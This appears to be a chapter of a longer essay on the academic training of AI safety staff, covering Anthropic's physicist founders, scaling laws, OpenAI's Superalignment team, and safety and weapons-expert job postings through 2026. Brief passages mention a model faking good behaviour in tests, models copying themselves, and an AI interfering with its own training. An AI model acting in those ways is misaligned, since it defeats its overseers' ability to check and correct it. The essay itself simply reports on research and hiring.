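In 2019, the year OpenAI advertised for social scientists, some of its other researchers were measuring how language models improve as they get bigger. Two of them, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, were theoretical physicists. Both left with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela to help found Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei left because he wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune (2023). Anthropic also seems to be the only lab whose staff an insider has publicly sorted by degree, and that breakdown covers its first year or so.

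### Nine physicists out of twelve

*How to become an AI safety researcher* is a set of interviews with eleven researchers. Most had started a doctorate, often in machine learning, and their most common first degrees were in computer science and mathematics. Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, replied in a comment on an internet forum, offering the company as a contrast. Of 24 technical staff, 12 had doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None of the 24 had a doctorate in machine learning, though Anthropic had hired two people with one by the time he posted.

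Of the 12 without doctorates, the largest group had studied computer science. Others had studied physics, mathematics, engineering or biology, and one had a GED, the American certificate for people who didn't finish high school. Jones said only that the survey was from "a while ago". It probably dates from 2021 or early 2022, since there were so few technical staff.

The three fields' shares of the 12 doctorates are 0.75, 0.167 and 0.083. The squares of these shares add up to 0.597, so the diversity index, which is one minus that sum, is 0.40. The maximum for three fields is 0.67.

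The index of 0.40 leaves out half of the staff, and Jones gave no exact numbers for the other half. His wording does set limits, though. Suppose each subject he mentioned had at least one graduate, and computer science had more than any other. Then between one and three of the 12 people without doctorates studied physics, and the whole group looks like this:

| Field | The 12 with doctorates | All 24 technical staff |
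|---|---|---|
| Physics | 9 (75%) | 10 to 12 (42–50%) |
| Computer science | 0 | 3 to 7 (13–29%) |
| Biology | 1 (8%) | 2 to 4 (8–17%) |
| Philosophy | 2 (17%) | 2 (8%) |
| Mathematics | 0 | 1 to 3 (4–13%) |
| Engineering | 0 | 1 to 3 (4–13%) |
| GED | 0 | 1 (4%) |

The index for all 24 is between 0.69 and 0.76 if the GED counts as a separate category. So the technical staff as a whole was much more mixed than those with doctorates, but physics was still the largest field.

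The "technical staff" included people who trained models and ran the computers, so some of the nine physicists may never have worked on safety. Jones called Anthropic an unusual organisation and didn't expect its makeup to generalise. He thought it represented a wider shift towards empirical work, but the degrees of one company's staff are not enough to establish that.

Another commenter found that one in eight research staff at Redwood Research, five in eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half at the Alignment Research Center had at least started a doctorate. The commenter didn't record what subjects the doctorates were in, so we can't calculate a comparable figure for physics.

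### Scaling laws

The work that Kaplan and McCandlish did at OpenAI would have looked familiar to any physicist. A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's error and the size of the model, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. For size, it takes the form

L ≈ (N₀/N)^α

where L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and N₀ and α are constants that researchers find by fitting a curve to experiments. The formula assumes that the model has enough data and computation. With logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line.

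In 2020 the OpenAI group put α at about 0.076. Making a model ten times bigger therefore multiplies its error by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a 16% reduction. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 16% again. The gains are small and expensive but predictable, so a lab can train a few cheap models and estimate the error of a very expensive one.

No one derived this from a theory of how neural networks learn. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said there was only inductive inference to suggest that the next two years would be like the last ten. Physicists have worked without an underlying theory before. Yao (2025), in *My infant year as an AI researcher*, compares AI research to the study of heat in the 17th century. Boyle's law related the pressure of a gas to its volume long before anyone knew what heat was, and laws like it still guided the people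 who later built engines.

Discovering scaling laws did not require physicists. In 2017, a team at Baidu led by Joel Hestness, who trained in computer architecture, had already published curves similar to the OpenAI group's. The OpenAI group measured the relation for language models in much more detail. Partly on the strength of these results, its members then led the work on GPT-3, a far larger model than its predecessors, though the first author of the GPT-3 paper, Tom Brown, was an engineer.

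### Friends, boredom and the job market

In Sozai's *Building Anthropic*, a transcript of a conversation among the company's founders, Kaplan says he went into AI because he had worked on physics for a long time and got bored, and because he wanted to spend more time with his friends. He had been a professor for about six years. Amodei says he never explicitly pitched the idea to Kaplan, but kept showing him results from AI models until Kaplan agreed that they were very general.

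The friendships were old. Chris Olah met Amodei and Kaplan when he was 19 and they were postdocs, and he later had the desk next to Amodei's at Google Brain. If one physicist brings in his physicist friends, who bring in theirs, a young company will end up full of physicists whether or not physics is useful for AI. Jones's count of nine physicists among 12 doctorates could therefore reflect a handful of personal connections rather than a strong preference for physicists.

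Kaplan thinks physics helped, mainly by encouraging ambition. He had the impression that AI researchers were "psychologically damaged" by the AI winter, a long period in which the field lost funding and prestige, and that grand ideas had become unacceptable. He says physicists are very arrogant and constantly attempt ambitious things. He connects this to safety, because people don't worry about powerful AI unless they first believe that AI could be powerful. Amodei agreed, but thought excessive caution was a problem across academia, except perhaps in theoretical physics. Both men are physicists, so their praise of physics should be discounted somewhat.

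Amodei came to AI through biology, though a coder classifying staff backgrounds would put him under physics because of his doctorate. In an interview transcript published by The Singju Post, he recalls that AI seemed to share something with the human brain but could grow larger and might eventually solve biological problems that people couldn't. He worked at Baidu and Google before OpenAI.

*Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation published by the venture capital firm a16z, spends about three minutes on why there are so many physicists in the field. Anjney Midha, an investor, said to Amodei that four of Anthropic's first seven co-founders had physics backgrounds. Three of them, Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish, have doctorates in physics, and Midha may have included someone with less formal training. Kaplan's doctorate, from Harvard, was in high-energy physics, according to the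 Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*.

Physicists who moved later give reasons that are as much about physics as about AI. Yao left a postdoc at Berkeley for Anthropic in October 2024. He thought theoretical physics had gone too long without new experiments, which made it hard to judge whose work mattered or to settle disagreements. He also wanted a field with more chances for young people. He considered quantum computing but decided the main obstacle there was building the machines.

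Dan Roberts, who has a physics doctorate from MIT and joined OpenAI in 2024, describes a similar change in the job market in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*. He says physicists who left universities used to go into quantitative finance, then data science, and then machine learning, which felt more like physics. His interviewer asked whether the influx was a coincidence, herd behaviour or a sign that physicists are especially suited to AI, and Roberts said it was all three. He also admitted that people make fun of physicists for applying their methods to problems that may not suit them.

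### An agenda built on experiments

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the clearest statement of what this staff wanted to do. The company argued that it's hard to make rapid progress in science without close contact with the thing you are studying. As an example, it noted that researchers had long assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks would get stuck in local minima, settings from which every small change makes the error worse, and so fail to learn. In practice, the networks learned very well. Theorists also hadn't anticipated adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network fail.

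Anthropic went further and argued that the experiments had to use the largest models, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Methods such as debate also don't work on models too weak to argue, and researchers need to see how a safety method changes as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them can provide convincing evidence of it.

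A safety lab that builds the most capable models may hasten the danger it is worried about, as Anthropic acknowledged. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it only for safety research, then began to release Claude once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. Critics reply that Amodei's group sped up AI more than its safety research could make up for, first by scaling up GPT at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. Settling this disagreement requires knowing how fast the other labs would have moved anyway, which no experiment can show.

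Much of the urgency also came from the scaling laws. Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 had used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected the largest training runs to grow by another factor of about 1,000 over five years. From this it inferred a chance of more than 10% that AI would reach broadly human level within a decade. The company extrapolated the growth in computation from measurements, but acknowledged that the step from there to "human level" was a matter of intuition.

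Because Anthropic didn't know how hard alignment would be, it planned for three cases. If alignment was easy, the main risks would be misuse and disruption to society. If it was hard but possible, the company's research could determine whether it succeeded. If it was practically impossible, the company's job would be to prove that and warn others. A model that behaved perfectly in every test could be safe or only pretending to be, so good test results might mean the easiest case or one of the worst. Anthropic thought telling the two apart would be very difficult with interpretability and nearly impossible without it.

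This plan gave people a smaller role than the one Irving and Askell had proposed four years earlier. Anthropic shared their worry that humans may give bad feedback or be fooled by a clever system, but it concluded that there could be enough supervision only if AI systems helped people supervise or partly supervised themselves. It said its evidence came mostly from computational experiments. A lab staffed by people who had run psychology experiments might have chosen differently, though so might a lab of physicists with weaker language models. Anthropic did have a societal impacts programme, covering bias, stereotypes and the economic effects of AI.

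### Interpretability under Olah

Olah, who has no degree, started Anthropic's interpretability work, so physics training was probably not what drew the company to the subject. He had worked on interpretability at Google Brain and then led research on it at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. When his team advertised for researchers, it said that most members had come from other fields, including physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualization and software engineering.

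Olah's team does mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work backwards from a trained network to the algorithms inside it. Anthropic compared this to reconstructing an unknown computer program from its machine code. The hope was that researchers could one day review a model as programmers review code, and find out whether it was deceiving them. Anthropic called this a "big, risky bet".

Roberts argues for a different approach from that of Olah's team, which wanted to know what particular parts of a network do. A gas contains far too many molecules to track, but physicists can derive its pressure and temperature from the molecules' average behaviour. Roberts thinks a similar method should work for neural networks, averaging over the parameters to explain large-scale behaviour such as writing a poem or solving an equation. He wrote a book with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin that applies these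 methods to deep learning.

Physics did influence the team's work in places. One of the main obstacles to interpreting a network is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts. In 2022 the team studied this in tiny artificial networks and looked for phase changes, sudden shifts like the freezing of water. They used a method familiar to physicists, building the simplest system that shows the effect, varying one quantity and mapping what happens. Kaplan and McCandlish were among the paper's authors, but the first author, Nelson Elhage, was a software engineer. At most, physicists brought useful methods to a programme that someone else had begun.

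### Learning from human and AI feedback

The feedback methods came from people with more mixed backgrounds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, was first author on the 2017 paper that made the method prominent. Jan Leike, also a computer scientist, who led the gridworlds paper at DeepMind, was a co-author, and Amodei was the last author.

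Amodei's group saw this method as a reason to build bigger models. He recalls in the founders' conversation that the models of the time weren't clever enough to learn from feedback on language. One of the founders adds that the scaling work took place inside the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, because forecasting AI's progress seemed important for getting people to take safety seriously. The early physicists are therefore hard to sort into "safety" and "capabilities", because they considered scaling to be both.

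Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of the human judgments. Developers write a list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using those principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. After that, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These picks replace people's choices about which answers are harmful.

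Kaplan recalls that early versions of the method were quite complicated, and that the team simplified them until they relied mostly on language models being good at multiple-choice exams. He attributed the method's success to simple things working really well in AI. Physicists claim this habit of simplifying problems as their own, and the staffing fits that claim. Kaplan helped to pioneer the method, and Yuntao Bai, the paper's first author, had also been a theoretical physicist. But Askell, the philosopher, was an author too, and someone had to decide what the principles should say, which physics doesn't help with.

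Of the three strands, scaling is the most closely connected to the physicists at Anthropic, followed by constitutional AI and then interpretability. That is roughly what one would expect if academic training influences how people work more than which problems they take on, though three cases can't establish this.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI, which had lost much of its early safety staff to Anthropic, announced a team called Superalignment in July 2023. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and set a goal of working out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then run many copies of it.

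OpenAI aimed the announcement at machine learning experts, including those who had never worked on alignment. It described the problem as fundamentally one of machine learning and advertised for research engineers, research scientists and research managers. It mentioned consulting experts from other disciplines about the human side of the problem, but the jobs were technical. Four years earlier, the company had said that safety research needed psychologists and economists.

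Both leaders were computer scientists. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, earned his doctorate at Toronto, and Leike earned his at the Australian National University. Nobody has published the whole team's degrees, but the members whose training is public had varied backgrounds. William Saunders studied computer science and dropped out of a doctorate in machine learning, according to *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which profiled him when he was on OpenAI's earlier alignment team. Jan Hendrik Kirchner has a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Leopold Aschenbrenner studied economics and mathematics.

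The team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, used a weak model to stand in for a human supervisor. The researchers trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels. To score the result, they measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one had closed:

recovered gap = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

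The ceiling here is the strong model's accuracy with correct labels. If the weak supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70%, then the student has recovered half of the gap, or (70 − 60)/(80 − 60). In the experiments, strong models usually did better than their supervisors, though they fell short of the ceiling, by a lot on some tasks.

The Superalignment team used a weak model in place of people, whereas Irving and Askell had used people in place of AI debaters because the models were too weak. The team's experiment was easy to repeat and measure, but a small model's mistakes may be quite unlike those of a tired or prejudiced person. The team acknowledged differences of this kind between its setup and the real problem.

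Two computer scientists led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and like Anthropic they chose experiments on large models, AI-assisted oversight and interpretability. This is some evidence against the idea that physicists gave Anthropic its agenda. The similarity may have more to do with both labs having large language models and the money to run them. However, the teams weren't independent, since many of their members had worked together at OpenAI and read the same papers.

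The team lasted less than a year. Saunders resigned in February 2024, and OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner that April. Sutskever and Leike left in May, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Kirchner also went there. Sutskever started a company, Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in August. He has a doctorate in computer science but studied physics first, so a count based on highest degrees would miss his physics training. These moves brought more people with machine learning backgrounds into Anthropic, which had no doctorates in the subject when Jones did his survey.

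### Physicists since 2024

No one has repeated Jones's count. Anthropic's *Join the team* still lists physics first among its employees' backgrounds, ahead of machine learning, public policy and business. The company also says that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, the same share as in Jones's survey. If three quarters of those PhDs were still in physics, about 375 of every 1,000 technical employees would have physics doctorates. That seems unlikely for a company that has grown so much and hired so many engineers, but the published figures don't rule it out.

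In 2025 Yao still described Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI. He left that September for Google DeepMind, partly because he objected to Anthropic's statements about China. Both he and Roberts are poor examples of safety staff, because Yao worked on making Claude more capable, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Roberts became a core contributor to o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. If they are typical, a lab could hire many physicists without adding any to its safety team.

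## Security specialists, engineers and weapons experts in job postings, 2023 to 2026

Between March 2023 and March 2026, the safety and security jobs that AI labs advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security more often than research. Part of this result comes from how the board chose which jobs to list, so it may exaggerate the change in whom the labs wanted since physicists and machine learning researchers started several of their safety teams.

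### Half of the lab postings called for security skills

The analysis covers 3,654 AI safety and security job postings from 540 organisations over three years. The analyst counted how often each of the job board's skill tags appeared and how often two tags appeared together, then repeated the count for different kinds of employer. Claude misclassified many private companies as nonprofits, so the analyst mostly sorted employers using simple rules, such as counting any organisation with "university" or "college" in its name as academic. More than half of the postings, many of them from small companies, did not fit into any group.

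The lab group has 645 postings from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, including 253 from Anthropic. Information security appears on 314 of the 645 postings (48.7%), software engineering on 253 (39.2%) and research on 239 (37.1%). Policy appears on only 90 (14%), strategy on 54 and operations on 42.

A posting can have several tags, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The 645 postings have an average of about 1.5 of the six tags above (992 in total). Of the 314 security postings, 129 also have the software engineering tag and 52 also have the research tag. At least 133 (314 − 129 − 52) therefore have neither, and people in those jobs probably publish very little.

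Other employers wanted quite different people:

| Employer | Postings | Research | Policy | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 645 | 37.1% | 14.0% | Information security |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54.4% | 39.1% | Research |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 40.4% | 74.9% | Policy |
| Universities | 229 | 85.6% | 22.3% | Research |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 46.6% | 29.8% | Research |

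Policy appears on 54.9% of postings from public institutions, but the UK AI Security Institute accounts for more than half of those postings, and its hiring resembles a lab's more than a ministry's. A third of its postings call for software engineering, compared with 12% at the other public institutions.

The labs placed 18% of all the postings but 46% of those that called for information security. Their security postings were also less often tagged as research, at about one in six, compared with 32 of 45 at universities.

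### How the board's choices raised the security share

In July 2024 the forum writer Raemon accused OpenAI of manipulativeness and recklessness in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024), and argued that the job board should stop advertising the company's jobs. The head of the job board replied that it had already tightened its OpenAI listings after critical news stories the month before. It had dropped jobs with a looser connection to safety and now listed only information security and direct safety roles, a small percentage of the jobs OpenAI advertised.

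The board's reasoning favoured security in particular. Its head argued that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world is better off if those models don't leak.

A rule like this raises the security share even if OpenAI's hiring stays the same. Suppose OpenAI has 40 openings that the board would once have listed, 10 of them in security. If the board drops 15 of the others, security rises from 25% of the listings to 40%. The pooled figures also give more weight to the period after the change, because 80,000 Hours went from listing an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 to 105 a month in 2024. It also reported seeing fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the year to early 2025, which may partly be a result of its own rule.

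The best correction would be to remove OpenAI's postings and count again, but the published tables don't separate them from those of Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The next best check is to look at Anthropic's postings, since the tighter rule applied to OpenAI. Information security appears on 45.5% of Anthropic's postings, or about 115 of 253. By subtraction, it appears on 199 of the other labs' 392 postings, or 50.8%.

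If the board left out about 45 OpenAI jobs unrelated to security, counting them would lower the other labs' share to 199/(392 + 45) = 45.5%, the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI hires so many people that the board could quite plausibly have omitted 45 such jobs in under two years. The rule change could therefore explain the whole gap, although the other labs may really have wanted more security staff than Anthropic did.

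Either way the correction is small. Security is still the most common tag at Anthropic, ahead of software engineering (41.5%) and research (39.1%).

80,000 Hours also chooses which of Anthropic's jobs to list on its board, which is a harder problem. A job protecting a model against theft qualifies easily, while a job improving the billing system doesn't, so 45.5% is a share of the jobs that 80,000 Hours considered important. Changes in the organisation's views can also affect the figures. Postings that called for policy skills became more common after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings. It's hard to tell how much of that increase came from employers.

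The analysis has no year-by-year figures for the labs, so it can't establish that their demand for security staff grew.

The tags also don't show what anyone studied. Someone hired to do information security might have a doctorate in cryptography, a first degree in computer science, or no degree and ten years of paid work testing the security of corporate networks. If most of the labs' security hires have computer science degrees, the mix of training on their safety teams has hardly changed, but if most learned on the job, the teams have gained a field that was almost absent in 2021. The tag may also cover two kinds of work, since some security staff protect the lab's own systems and others study how criminals could use its models to attack other people.

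### Research as a share of all openings

Denain and Hutcheson counted all the roles on the labs' own hiring pages, so their figures don't depend on which roles the board selected. Research made up only 7% of openings at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic. Sales and related work, the largest category at both companies, had grown over the previous year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

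OpenAI had 21 openings for people to work on its own computer chips, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its listed roles. That implies around 700 openings in total, of which the 7% in research would be around 50. Those 50 or so would include research on making models more capable, so the number of openings for safety researchers was presumably well below 50.

Research makes up 12% of Anthropic's openings in Denain and Hutcheson's count and 39% of its postings on the job board. Both figures can be right if the board lists a larger share of research jobs than of other jobs. For example, if a lab has 100 openings, 12 of them in research, and the board lists 20, including 8 research jobs, then research makes up 40% of the lab's postings on the board. Denain and Hutcheson also counted at a single point in time, while the board's figures cover three years. The board's research tag is broader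 as well, because a job can be tagged as both research and "software engineering".

Denain and Hutcheson give no figure for security, so there is no outside source against which to check the board's security figure, its most striking number. Their count does show that the board covers only a small part of the labs' hiring. The 28 OpenAI roles the board listed in August 2026 were about 4% of the company's openings, if it still had around 700.

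### Experts on weapons and cyberattacks

The text of the postings is much more informative than the skill tags, which are too coarse to pick out biologists or chemists. The job board might file them under "research" or "policy".

OpenAI began advertising for security specialists, engineers and weapons experts in October 2023, three months after it announced Superalignment. Its *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced a team called Preparedness, which would find out whether the company's models could help cause a catastrophe. The team would cover four kinds of risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, models that copy and adapt themselves, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Its leader, Aleksander Madry, was a professor on leave from MIT, where he ran a centre for machine learning. But the company wanted recruits from "diverse technical backgrounds",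 and according to the technology news site DIGIT, the first two openings were for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer.

OpenAI's *National Security Threat Researcher* (2024), a job advertisement that survives in a copy from February 2024, asks for "hands-on experience with national security threat prevention, preferably in cybersecurity". Applicants also needed some familiarity with software engineering, but machine learning experience was only a bonus. The advertisement doesn't ask for a degree.

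The team's colleagues cared about more than expertise. In a forum post, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, one of them hoped it would find excellent people who "really get AGI risk" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). A weapons inspector who thought such fears overblown might not have met that standard.

OpenAI also planned to look for recruits among the top contenders in a contest, which offered $25,000 in credits for its models to each of the ten best entries describing a plausible catastrophic misuse. This was an unusually open way to hire because it tested people's ideas rather than what they had studied. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis, disrupting flights by radio and tampering with patients' doses of medicine. About 70% of the entrants emphasised persuasion, including online radicalisation and political influence.

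Persuasion was also the first risk on OpenAI's list, but the 2024 posting's examples of the backgrounds the team wanted were cybersecurity, CBRN and national security or public safety, with nothing like psychology or political communication. One posting can't establish that the team had no people with those backgrounds, but it suggests that OpenAI saw weapons as a subject for specialists and persuasion as one its existing staff could study.

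In early 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness team was watching for catastrophic misuse by people. A later posting, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, also lists predicting "misalignment propensities", meaning a model's tendencies to act against its developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* covers safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. This wider work brought the threat specialists closer to the problems that alignment researchers had been working on since 2016.

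### What the postings ask for

OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* doesn't list biology or chemistry among its requirements, although the researcher is responsible for the scientific validity of the team's tests. The listed requirements are mostly engineering skills, such as "ML research engineering" and experience building applications on language models. OpenAI had also advertised a more senior job in the same area, *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2025).

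The biologist's job is in a different department, which investigates abuse. OpenAI asks for "at least 8 years of technical CBRN experience" and deep knowledge of a field such as biodefence or microbiology in its posting for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The specialist needs only enough technical fluency to work with engineers. In this case OpenAI split the work between two people instead of looking for one who could do both.

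In its posting for a *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, Anthropic seeks someone with "deep domain expertise in nuclear physics, nuclear engineering, or nuclear security" who can also train machine learning models and write production-quality code. The company acknowledges that this combination is rare and encourages nuclear experts to apply even if they lack some of the other skills.

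For chemistry, Anthropic put subject knowledge first. Its posting for a *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) describes a good candidate as having a "Ph.D. in Chemistry, Chemical Engineering, or a related field" and five to eight or more years in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. Much of the job is technical, including designing tests and analysing how people could make or use these weapons, but a researcher who classified staff by job title would count this chemist as policy staff.

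Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) extended this kind of hiring to conventional arms in August. It requires "deep, applied expertise in weapons systems", gained, for example, at a military laboratory or an arms manufacturer, and an understanding of the laws on weapons. The manager decides where legitimate engineering ends and weapons development begins, which is difficult because the same guidance software could steer a delivery drone or a missile. The job also covers autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval.

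Cyber experts can join labs through more practical roles. In its 2026 posting for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm*, Anthropic asks for knowledge of "offensive techniques, exploit development, malware analysis, or vulnerability research" and experience reviewing abuse in large volumes. The analyst mostly judges suspicious accounts and conversations, and may have to handle urgent cases at weekends.

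| Posting | Subject expertise sought | Machine learning or software | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, national security | Threat prevention | Familiarity with software engineering | $370,000 |
| OpenAI, biosafety | 8 years in CBRN | Enough to work with engineers | $158,400–320,000 |
| Anthropic, nuclear | Nuclear physics, engineering or security | Machine learning and Python | $315,000–340,000 |
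| Anthropic, chemical | Chemistry PhD and 5–8+ years in weapons defence | None listed | $245,000–285,000 |
| Anthropic, conventional weapons | Applied weapons expertise | Preferred | $245,000–285,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cybersecurity | SQL or Python | $285,000–330,000 |

The nuclear role pays at least $30,000 more than the chemical one, possibly because Anthropic has to compete with other technology companies for people who can train models. The same seems to be true at OpenAI. Axios' *Help wanted* put base pay for an OpenAI researcher on biological and chemical risks at $295,000 to $445,000, well above the range for the biosafety specialist. The jobs may also differ in seniority, so these pay gaps are only weak evidence of how the labs value the two kinds of training.

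In all four Anthropic postings in the table, the formal minimum is a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, even in the one that describes a chemist with a doctorate. The company's biology postings also allow experience in place of a degree. *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* lists either an "advanced degree (MS or PhD) in the biological sciences" or significant professional experience. *Biological Safety Research Scientist* lists doctorates in subjects from virology to computational biology, "OR equivalent professional experience". The postings therefore show which subject Anthropic wanted its recruit to know, but not whether the person hired had a degree in it.

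These postings are also easy to count twice. Anthropic had advertised the chemical weapons job on January 13, 2026, more than three months before the April posting. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* reported in March on what looks like the same vacancy. Anthropic may have wanted to hire several chemists or had trouble filling the job.

By July 2026, Axios had counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent specific harms, from nuclear weapons to financial scams. A spokesperson said that naming the exact harm in each job title helped the company reach the right candidates. Biology had its own team and management by then, and Anthropic advertised for a *Research Manager, Biological Safety* to lead the engineers who build the team's tests and filters.

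### What an expert does in a model test

OpenAI wants its biosafety specialist to consider how a malicious person might use a model to plan an attack, design a laboratory procedure, obtain materials, fix problems and use the result. Many would-be attackers would get stuck at one of these stages. The specialist knows which stages are hard in practice and can focus tests of the model on them instead of on textbook facts.

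Next, the expert writes questions and scenarios for those stages and decides what counts as success. Someone also has to decide how high a score would be worrying. At Anthropic, the biosecurity researcher on the Frontier Red Team sets these "thresholds of concern" based on the scientific literature. It's better to set them before the test, because afterwards people may be tempted to call whatever the model scored acceptable.

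Engineers can then run the model on the questions, but they can't easily grade the answers. A procedure that fails because of one mistake may look just as convincing to a programmer as one that works. Irving and Askell saw the same difficulty in asking laypeople to judge medical malpractice. Hiring an expert solves it more directly than debate does, as long as the model knows no more than the expert.

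A model can also answer every question correctly and still add little to the danger, if an attacker could have managed without it. The team that advertised Anthropic's nuclear job therefore works with government laboratories and national security agencies on tests of uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have the model's help. In its simplest form,

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

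If 10 of 50 volunteers complete a harmless stand-in task with ordinary internet access, and 25 of another 50 complete it with both internet access and the model, the uplift is 30 percentage points (50% − 20%). The expert is needed to choose a stand-in that is safe to attempt but requires the same skills as the real task, because a poor choice could make a dangerous model look harmless.

Anthropic says its nuclear risk assessments directly inform decisions about whether to release a model. At OpenAI, the biosafety specialist summarises findings in short assessments for other teams and the company's leaders. The specialist also runs a bounty programme that pays outside researchers who find ways to get dangerous biological information out of a model. Before anyone is paid, the specialist reviews the biological risk of the submissions.

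After a model's release, the experts help build classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. These requests are so rare that even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. If 10 conversations in a million are dangerous, a filter that catches 9 of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Somebody has to tell a chemistry student from a bomb-maker in the flagged conversations, or explain to the engineers how the filter could do so. Anthropic lists experience with this problem as an advantage for its conventional weapons role.

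### Google DeepMind's team

Google DeepMind described its safety hiring in more detail than the other labs, but only for one team. The AGI Safety & Alignment team developed from two earlier groups, including Irving's scalable alignment team. It works on alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. It grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August, when it put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is counted.

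Together, the two increases (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90) mean the team nearly doubled in about 20 months. If it had 30 to 50 people by the end of that period, it had roughly 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. Some of the growth may have come from the merger with Google Brain that April. The count excludes Google DeepMind staff who worked on the safety of current products or on defending models against attack.

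In early 2025 the team opened a new hiring round for research scientists and research engineers. It planned to hire mainly engineers at first and to split later offers more evenly between the two roles. Strong software engineers needed only some background in machine learning. Engineers didn't need a doctorate, and research scientists could instead show comparable research skill. These requirements were looser than the career guide's warning about PhDs at DeepMind suggested, and the team said that people often overestimated what it was looking for.

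Its interviewers might ask whether a helpful AI system would interfere with its own training if it found out how the training worked. The question has no correct answer. They wanted to see how a candidate would think about a confusing problem, and didn't mind if the candidate asked what the technical terms meant. A philosopher might do well on that question, but would still need programming skills for most of the jobs.

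The round put engineers first at a time when the team was much shorter on people than on computing power. One of its leaders guessed that a given percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same increase in computing power, at least for increases below 25%. He also thought that much of the important work was fairly obvious and mainly needed people to do it well, which is a good reason to hire engineers. Team members largely chose their own projects.

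Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the team didn't advertise in this round for biologists or chemists, although testing for dangerous capabilities was one of its two main areas of work. It may have relied on experts elsewhere in Google or outside the company. Its papers can't show whether it did. Over one year, about ten team members supervised around 50 outside researchers, producing about 25 papers, so an author list from that period could easily contain as many visitors as employees.

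### How many safety staff there were in 2026

Olson's staffing figures are available only second-hand, in Mentat's short summary *Safety's rounding error*. According to the summary, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in March 2026, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three.

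If these numbers are right, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 between them. Four months later, Anthropic told Axios that it employed hundreds of people dedicated to safety, which would mean at least 200 at that company alone. Anthropic was probably counting people whom Olson had left out, though its safety staff may instead have grown extremely fast that spring.

Mentat notes that the column's definition of a safety role is unclear. Among the advertised jobs, a count of alignment researchers would leave out the analyst who reviews suspected hackers' accounts, the chemist who writes the explosives policy and probably the engineer who protects the model from theft. About half of the labs' postings on the 80,000 Hours board called for security skills, so including or excluding security staff could change the total a great deal.

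## Philosophers, clinicians and social scientists inside the labs, 2024 to 2026

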